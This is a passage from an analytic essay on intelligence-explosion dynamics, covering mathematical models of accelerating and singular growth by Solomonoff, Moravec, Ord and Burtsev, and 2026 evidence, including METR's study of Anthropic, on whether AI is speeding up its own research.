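Faster progress in a narrow area could also spread to other fields indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system working only to improve its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples or keeps learning on the job. Models built on it could then quickly pick up skills in fields with little data.

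### Ways round the shortage

The quickest way to do more research with the same chips is to run smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that a company that can learn what it needs from tests a thousandth of the usual size can run a thousand times as many. But if this ratio stays fixed, it speeds up research only once and doesn't determine whether progress accelerates. For smaller experiments to affect acceleration, AI would have to become steadily better at drawing conclusions from them.

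The study by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that small experiments can sometimes show which designs will do better at larger scale. They detected the Transformer's growing advantage in networks with fewer than 30 million weights by comparing how performance improved with size. But they already knew which design had won. A researcher with a thousand untested designs would have to run a series of tests on each one, and the measured rates of improvement would have to hold over a much wider range of sizes.

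AI could also design better chips, which existing factories could then make. The history of Moore's law gives an r of around 5, which suggests that this loop would be strong if AI did the research. But it would be slow, because a new chip typically takes a year or more to design and several months to manufacture. Building more chip factories takes even longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid technological progress will set off an "industrial explosion", a sustained increase in how fast industry expands.

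Money connects these loops, because a company can spend the revenue from a better model on chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues observe that this is already happening at individual companies, without any visible effect on the wider economy. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their expansion, so the loop currently also depends on investors' expectations. A single company can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole can get more only if manufacturers produce more.

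The times in this table are rough and assume that people build things at about the speed they do now:

| Loop | What happens in one round | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI finds better algorithms, and the company trains a new model | Months |
| Chip design | AI designs a better chip, and existing factories make it | One to three years |
| Chip production | Manufacturers build and equip new factories | Two to five years |
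| Reinvested revenue | Sales of a better model pay for more chips and data | Months if chips are available, years if factories must come first |

In a 2026 paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out when such loops together make growth accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues apply their result to AI. Suppose software, chips and data all increase by about 1%, in the proportions the loops tend to produce. Growth accelerates if the amounts added to them each year then rise by more than 1%.

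Under some simplifying assumptions, growth accelerates if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1: software that improves software, revenue that pays for training compute and data, and revenue that pays for research compute. With invented strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, no channel would be enough on its own, but together they total 1.1. Software with an r below 1 could therefore still contribute to an explosion.

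The condition doesn't include how long each loop takes. If software improvement alone is strong enough, progress could accelerate from one model to the next, within months. If it needs the other channels, the acceleration has to wait for new chips and data centres. Progress would still continue in the meantime, since the world's stock of AI chips is already growing fast. But keeping up even that pace requires a great deal of construction, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

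## How growth could accelerate, and what would end it

A feedback loop that takes months or years at first may get shorter as AI does more of the work. The simplest model of this goes back to Solomonoff. Suppose chips double in speed every two years, and AIs running on the latest chips take over designing the next ones. Each doubling then halves the time to the next, from two years to one year to six months, so any number of doublings would fit within four years. Yudkowsky later made the same calculation.

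The model works only if computers do the thinking. Chip engineers have long used computers, but *Sustained Strong Recursion* suggests that giving Intel's engineers much older or much newer machines would change the 18-month doubling time by only about a month, because their computers were not what limited their progress.

In his own, slightly more complicated equations, Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years if the computer science community stays the same size, and every two years once AI has doubled it. How fast AI joins the community depends on spending. If one year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the initial price of computing, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

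He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He thought the weakest assumption was that costs would keep falling, since that had required radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years, and compared the effect to people receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

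In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that computers produce knowledge and that knowledge improves computers, and examined how strong this feedback must be for growth to become infinite. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, both grow exponentially. If knowledge makes each computer faster and also increases the number of computers, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and both reach infinity at a finite date in his equations.

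Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that if x grows at the rate x^p, any p above 1 makes it reach infinity in a finite time, so p can be much lower than 2. Suppose x starts at 1, and one unit of time is how long x would take to grow 2.7-fold if its initial percentage growth rate stayed constant. Then x reaches infinity after one unit if p is 2, after 10 if p is 1.1, and after 100 if p is 1.01. Moravec also found that growth can accelerate forever without x ever reaching infinity. For example, if x grows at the rate x × (1 + log x), it rises from 1 to about 600 in two units of time and to 194 million in three, but remains finite.

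The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought this last kind more plausible. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes his reasoning that if a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, its total value to n users rises as n × log n. Jones's equation, with its λ and β, cannot produce this kind of growth once AI does all the research, because any acceleration then leads to infinity at a finite date.

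### Improvement in rounds

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that these infinities come largely from treating improvement as continuous. In a continuous equation, every tiny gain immediately starts to produce further gains. Real feedback loops take time to complete. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI research, each step is a new model and can take months.

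Suppose that each generation takes a year and adds the square of the current capability:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3,263,442 |
| Average doubling time during the year, in months | | 12 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Under the same rule, a continuous equation reaches infinity at the end of the first year, whereas capability that improves in rounds has only doubled by then. It eventually outgrows every exponential, but it can't become infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Capability stays finite under any rule for the gains, as long as the generation time has a lower limit. The doubling time can still shrink towards zero, as it does here, so a shrinking doubling time doesn't show that growth will reach infinity at a finite date.

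Growth can be singular only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. The next table shows two patterns for the length of the rounds and two for the gains. In every case, the first round takes 12 months and raises capability from 1 to 2.

| After round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months passed, if each round takes half as long as the last | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 23.98 | Never reaches 24 |
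| Months passed, if rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 … months | 12 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 27.4 | 35.1 | No limit |
| Capability, if every round adds 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 | No limit |
| Capability, if each gain is half the last | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.88 | 2.94 | 2.998 | Never reaches 3 |

If rounds of improvement take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, each half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If each round adds 1 to capability, capability passes every finite level before month 24, even though the gains never grow. If the gains halve too, capability that starts at 1 never reaches 3. If the rounds instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, their total length has no limit. Only finitely many rounds then fit before any date, so capability can't become infinite in finite time, however large the finite gain from each round.

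Ord states the general rule as a theorem. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ … for the generation times and G₁, G₂, G₃ … for the gains. Growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … is infinite

Growth is singular, meaning that capability goes to infinity in a finite time, only if the gains per round are large enough and the rounds shorten fast enough. Exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other. Ord compares two extreme processes. In one, capability A is multiplied by 2^A in every round, but the nth round takes 1/n years. In the other, the nth round adds only 1/n to capability but takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is very slightly shorter. Only the second process is singular.

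Whether growth is singular can matter very little in practice, because it depends on what happens after infinitely many rounds, and people would live through only the early ones. Starting from a capability of 1, the non-singular process reaches 2,048 in under two years and a 620-digit number three months later. By then the singular process has only just passed 3, and it takes about a century to reach infinity.

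### How short a round can get

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come close to zero. In his examples, an AI can redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but better methods for the initial training of a model take months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades. By comparison, manufacturers need a few years to build another factory with existing equipment.

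The fastest loops probably stop producing gains first. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same, so Ord expects the gains to end quickly. Further gains require a better model, and each cycle of the loop then takes as long as training does. Eth and Davidson considered an AI that speeds up training, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. That would satisfy the condition on generation times if it could continue forever, but nobody expects training time to shrink without limit.

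If the generation time has a floor, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly pass through these phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth accelerates.
3. The rounds are as short as they can get, and capability grows exponentially again, at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

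The following example uses invented numbers. Capability doubles each round until the last phase, when the gains shrink in proportion to the remaining distance to a ceiling of one million.

| Phase | Length of each round | Duration of the phase | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 12 months | 24 months | 4 |
| Speeding up | 9, 6, 4, 3 and 2 months | 24 months | 128 |
| Machine speed | 1 month | 10 months | 131,072 |
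| Levelling off | 1 month | 5 months | 989,000 |

The growth rate rises for only two years, until capability reaches 128. It then stays constant at one doubling a month, and most of the rise in capability happens during this period. A critic could rightly say that progress had stopped accelerating just before the year with the largest gains.

The constant doubling per round is an assumption. If a more capable AI made bigger improvements in each round, growth would keep accelerating even after the rounds stopped getting shorter, as in the table with one-year generations. If ideas became harder to find, the gains per round would shrink, and machine speed might bring only steady additions instead of doublings. A floor on the generation time rules out singular growth in both cases, but it doesn't determine which would happen.

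### The choice of scale

Whether progress counts as "exponential" or "accelerating" also depends on how people measure capability. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, uses chess to argue against Good. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, although computing power and algorithms improved exponentially.

Ord's answer to such claims is the same one that applied to Thorstad's chess figures. Elo ratings are logarithms, so it is equally correct to describe a steady rise in rating as exponential growth in the odds of winning.

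The table shows a made-up AI that becomes more reliable every year, measured in three ways:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tasks per failure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Exponential |
| Logarithm of that number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Straight line |
| Share of tasks it gets right | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | Levelling off |

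The same progress in AI can look like an explosion when plotted as the number of tasks per failure and like a stall when plotted as a percentage success rate. Which curve is more informative depends on what the AI is for. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% hardly matters for a system that answers trivia questions. But if a system has to complete a research project of 10,000 steps without a mistake, the same improvement in its success rate per step raises its chance of finishing from practically nothing to about 37%.

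Whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, depends less on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. But the percentage of correct answers can't exceed 100%, so the number of tasks per failure could become infinite just because the AI had stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

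Ord applies this to METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the routine computer work that METR tests. It could still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas, and another model might do the same work with far less computation. So even a time horizon that rose rapidly towards infinity would be weak evidence of superintelligence.

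### Why early measurements can't settle it

Two companies could each complete five generations in 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, after which the generation time keeps halving at the first company but stays at 0.75 months at the second. For the first 23.25 months, nobody could tell the companies apart. In the next 0.75 months, the first would go through infinitely many generations, while the second would go through one.

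Ord concludes from cases like this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that whether growth is singular depends on its entire path, including the part still to come, and that slow growth in one period can be made up in another. Measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless researchers are confident about the form of the equation.

Rising growth rates are not enough to make capability infinite at a finite date either. Capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30% and so on will be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would stay finite if this pattern continued. Jones's equation, by contrast, would lead an economist to expect infinity at a finite date.

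Measurements can still help. If a 1% rise in capability speeds up progress by more than 1%, Ord counts that as some evidence for an explosion; if the speedup is smaller, he counts it as some evidence against. He would also look at whether this effect is getting stronger, and at how far and how fast the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for training. The reports would show how soon the next steps could follow, though not whether an explosion was coming, and generation time is much easier to measure than intelligence.

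Estimates of r, the returns to research, are useful in the same limited way, because even a precise value would hold only over the measured range.

### The reproduction number

The mathematician Mikhail Burtsev approaches the problem as an epidemiologist would. The reproduction number of a disease is how many new infections each infection causes, and an outbreak grows if the number is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

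R = χ × a / σ

In the formula R = χa/σ, a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, review and training, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose a 1% improvement could make research 2% more productive, but only 60% of that benefit remains. If the same improvement makes further progress 1% harder, R is 0.6 × 2 / 1, or 1.2.

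The effects of an improvement grow from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The formula does not tie this threshold to human-level AI. The idea is similar to Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor and to the condition that r exceed 1. Burtsev adds χ, which lets a company change R without changing its models. If people take too long to check what the AI produces, or if good ideas never reach the next training run, R may stay below 1 even with an excellent AI researcher.

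Generation time limits growth in Burtsev's model too. The effect of an improvement can grow at most R-fold in each generation, however much research the company does in that time. If generations last six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double with an R of 1.2, and at least six months with an R of 2.

In the basic version of the model, more staff and chips speed up progress but don't change R. A company that spends heavily can therefore advance quickly with an R well below 1, and one whose R has just passed 1 may notice nothing unusual. Burtsev agrees with Ord that the speed of progress alone is poor evidence about R, and he proposes measuring the parts of the formula directly. Those measurements would be more informative, but nobody has made them yet.

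Competing companies can exceed the threshold of 1 together even when none does so alone. Suppose that at each of two companies, an improvement leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement at the same company and 0.4 times as much at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. The total across both companies is 1.1, which estimates based on a single company could miss.

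To show what R does over time, Burtsev simulated a field that gets harder as it approaches a fixed limit. He placed human-level AI halfway to the limit and superintelligence at 80%, and set the pace so that human-level AI would arrive after 24 years without any feedback, in line with a survey of experts. He then varied only a:

| Value of a | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
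|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 years |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 53 years |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 12 years |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 years |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 5 months |

Burtsev chose the values of a to produce different outcomes, so these are illustrations, not forecasts. They show that little changes abruptly at the threshold. With a at 0.5, R never comes near 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. With a at 3, R only just exceeds 1 and falls below it again well before AI reaches human level, but takeoff shrinks from 72 years to 12. An explosion in the ordinary sense, one that is over within months, requires an R far above 1.

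In all these runs, R eventually falls towards zero, because progress becomes extremely hard near the limit. A new kind of model could raise the limit and push R above 1 again. An intelligence explosion might therefore come in several bursts, with slower periods in between while researchers look for the next breakthrough.

### Ceilings

Sandberg points out that a model that predicts infinite growth can be useful even if growth never becomes infinite. The population model that Thorstad cites, for example, fitted the data well until about 1970. For AI, the practical question is how capable it could become before the equations stopped fitting.

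The laws of physics leave a great deal of room for AI systems to grow. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of space can hold. For a system with a radius of one metre and a mass of one kilogram, the limit is about 10⁴³ bits. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, so the bound allows roughly 10³⁰ times as much. The bound does not show how to build such a memory or what an AI could do with it, and silicon chips will reach their own limits long before they approach this one.

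Physics also limits growth over long periods. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the 100th year and the 200th, that volume grows at most eightfold, whereas something that doubles every year doubles a hundred times. Exponential growth in physical resources must therefore end, although this limit would hardly affect a takeoff lasting a few years on one planet.

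The best possible algorithms may be a much closer limit. Every task requires some minimum amount of computation, and a program that reaches that minimum can't be made more efficient. Ord adds that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of some other design, in which case AI that could only refine neural networks would stop improving below the level that design could reach. A lack of training data could also leave an AI brilliant in some fields and ordinary in others. Finally, a system might become too complicated for its own researchers to improve.

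Some problems can't be solved by intelligence alone, however great. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, a forecaster who wants to see 20 days further ahead needs initial measurements about a thousand times as precise. A perfect chess player who starts without a queen will still lose to a good opponent. And when the available facts fit several theories equally well, even a perfect reasoner needs an experiment to choose between them.

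Another difficulty, which Solomonoff noted, is that people react to predictions, so publishing one can change what happens. If an AI announces that a bank will fail on Friday, customers may withdraw their money on Thursday. He observed that in some cases no public prediction would be correct, however intelligent the predictor.

These limits mean that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing, but they don't place the ceiling near human level. A superintelligence could still forecast the weather better than people can, even if it couldn't do so perfectly. Chalmers's point that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the upper limit also applies here, since a brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on 20 watts. The ceiling for the methods companies use today is far less certain. It could be slightly or far above human level, and progress would look much the same in either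 case until AI came close to it.

### A constant tenfold speed-up

Ord doesn't find it reassuring that singular growth is hard to achieve. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the curve of progress would keep its shape, with no acceleration after the initial change. But each year would still bring as much progress as people would have made in a decade.

Algorithmic efficiency has been doubling about every nine months. If progress were ten times faster, it would double every 27 days and grow by a factor of about 10,000 in a year. Legislators, courts and safety researchers who still worked at human speed would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. A company six months behind the leader would be behind by as much progress as now takes five years.

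## What measurements at AI companies show

The speed of progress alone is weak evidence of how strong the feedback loop is, so economists have tried to estimate its strength directly. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues concluded from published figures that the loop was probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration without more chips and staff. Seven weeks later METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data, reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic was still adding chips and staff while its progress sped up.

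### A test with three factors

The test asks whether a gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further gain at least as large, by way of a better model and more productive research. It multiplies three quantities:

returns to research (r) × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, as described earlier. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency has the same effect. That leaves only the effect of capability on research, and the condition becomes

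1 × (research gain per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

It holds if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is 0.15.

When efficiency doubles, the next model's score rises by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the amount of effective research. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

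Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual gain from a staff survey in the system card (a company's description of a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points means that productivity doubled about every 8 points, or rose by 9% per point, which is well short of 15%.

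None of these inputs is firm, and r matters most. The next table takes some of the values of r that follow from published estimates of algorithmic progress and gives the gain in research that each would require:

| Returns to research (r) | ECI points within which research must double | Gain in research needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 2.6 | 70-fold |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 12-fold |
| 1.8 | 8.1 | 3.9-fold |
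| 3.3 | 15 | 2.1-fold |

A fourfold gain is just enough if r is 1.8 and far more than enough if r is 3.3, so the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on the value of r, which nobody has measured well.

The fourfold gain is doubtful too, but the error is probably in the other direction, since Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very probably an overestimate. It also applies only to people's work, which is just one of the inputs to research. Ho and Whitfill's assumptions give labour a weight of one third, so four times as much labour makes research only 1.6 times as productive, a gain of about 3% per point. And the survey was about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points run to Opus 4.8, so the two figures don't quite match.

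The 6.5 figure has a problem too, because better algorithms may not be interchangeable with more compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important algorithms help mainly at large scale, a slope estimated from compute may not apply to algorithmic efficiency.

Finally, the 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The latest point could have brought a 15% gain even if the average is 9%, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

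### What staff say about their own productivity

Self-reports are the most common kind of evidence, and the numbers have climbed quickly. *When AI Builds Itself*, the June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, added a count of code. The table puts that count beside the surveys:

| Measure | When | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of work reported by 349 technical workers | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
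| Productivity reported by Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 4 times |
| The same, using Claude Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | About 6 times |
| The same, using Anthropic's best unreleased model | October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Code merged per day by each Anthropic contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |

The first row comes from a METR survey across many workplaces, and METR's *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The figures of 6 and 12 come from informal Slack polls, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes in its account of the November study.

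Taken at face value, the step from 6 to 12 would be important because it is a doubling, and with r at 1 the threshold requires a doubling for every 4.5 ECI points. If the unreleased model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, and research rises in step with staff productivity, then productivity is now rising fast enough to meet the threshold. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

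There is also direct evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's first controlled trial, in 2025, experienced programmers took about 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them faster. In May 2026, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of automated research showed little about the overall level of risk, partly because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeats the criticism of the survey, in which only 16 people took part. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration well before AI could do all the research.

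Repeating the trial has become difficult because programmers no longer want to work without AI. METR has them list tasks and then forbids AI on a random selection. METR (2026) explained in February that participants had started to leave some tasks off the list. One participant avoided listing tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. AI helps most on these tasks, so a trial without them understates the benefit. The 2025 result is now out of date, and there is no equally rigorous one to replace it.

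### Counting code and counting projects

The count of merged code doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase in merged code implies about a researcher's total output. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled that output.

Suppose code accounts for a third of what goes into a research project, in the sense that multiplying the code by eight multiplies the project's output by the cube root of eight, which is two. If code accounts for half, the same increase in code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

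Kwa's result depends on a line of code being worth as much now as before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is only fourfold, and the gains in the two cases shrink to 1.6 and 2. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own and says that others at METR disagree. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no person besides Kwa did.

Favaro and Clark reported another kind of test, in which human researchers and Claude made decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. According to Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to make something run better, though the same models often fail at complex debugging. These results may not contradict the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues saw in their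 research agents, because making a good decision when asked for one is different from knowing, days into a project, that the plan needs to change.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. A bigger difficulty is that the index measures Claude's share of the work, which can differ from its share of the progress. If staff continued with 100 projects and Claude took on 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude would lead 26% of the projects without replacing anyone. The company would get at most 35% more research, and perhaps very little. The index would also be 26% if Claude had instead taken over the 26 hardest of the 100 projects.

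OpenAI announced that month, in *Research Acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The security news site Help Net Security pointed out that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Like Anthropic's index, the announcement describes what AI does inside the company but doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

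### METR's study of Anthropic

METR tried to measure that directly. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on his blog thezvi. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, spending on AI agents over time, and staff numbers. It also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic held back a small amount of other information.

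The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two years.

METR's overall judgement is a little more cautious than the measurement. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Members of the team disagreed with each other.

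METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Such a comparison is fair only if old and new models are dated the same way, because a model appears earlier if it is dated by the end of its training rather than by its release.

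METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from AI, though Infobae notes that METR attaches a lot of uncertainty to this number. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. At 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would account for an increase from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes for the remaining 0.2.

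That estimate is broadly consistent with Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. An increase to 1.7 times is less than a doubling, and a few months of data can't show that it will last. But METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

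According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise makes the finding somewhat more credible, since people who already believed in an explosion might have been more likely to see one in ambiguous data. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and he draws much more pessimistic conclusions from the report than METR does.

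### How a twelvefold gain could double the pace

METR says that its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, although staff claim to be 12 times as productive. Under Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, 12 times as much labour gives 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, times as much research, which is close to METR's estimate. The 12 is too unreliable for this agreement to prove much, but the calculation does show that a large gain for individuals and a modest one for the company can both be real.

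Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that in METR's view AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement in full.

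METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. It found no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and no strongly diminishing returns. This finding bears on the earlier arguments about bottlenecks, but it is the one METR is least confident in. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it warns that it may have missed important ones.

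The study provides little evidence about work that is hard to grade, because its index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can score. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is concerned the acceleration might be limited to these tasks and not extend to "messy" ones. METR also gives reasons the study could underestimate the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and in the past the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

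### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its general conclusions and say which of them relied on the removed evidence, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning that connects that evidence to the conclusions.

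McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a road map" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because if METR is right about the danger of acceleration, publishing the methods behind it would increase the danger. It is also convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders can't tell how many of the cuts it justifies.

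The public therefore has to trust METR more than METR thinks ideal. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and evidence that its AI speeds up its own research might attract investors. But such evidence might also bring regulation, and Anthropic's own public report had understated the acceleration. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

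Even with full access, the evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to fit it together.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. People already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report, thinks it has. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands under the policy.

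### The case that the trend has not changed

In a September essay, two months before METR's report, Ramez Naam argued that the public measurements did not show an intelligence explosion. For example, he read the results of successive models on tasks taken from OpenAI's own research as roughly flat, although a feedback loop ought to show up there first.

The general trend in capability supports him. According to Epoch AI's September figures, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, which is about 16 points a year. If AI had doubled the pace of the whole field, the best score should have risen by roughly 30 points in those thirteen months, but it rose by 17.

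METR's finding doesn't contradict this directly. It concerns one company and includes models that the public has not seen. Mowshowitz concedes that, from the released Claude models alone, one can argue that the rate didn't change apart from a single step up with Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models make that reading untenable. If he is right, the public trend should steepen as companies release those models, unless they keep holding their best ones back. Until it does, a sceptic can reasonably say that the acceleration appears only in data that outsiders can't examine.

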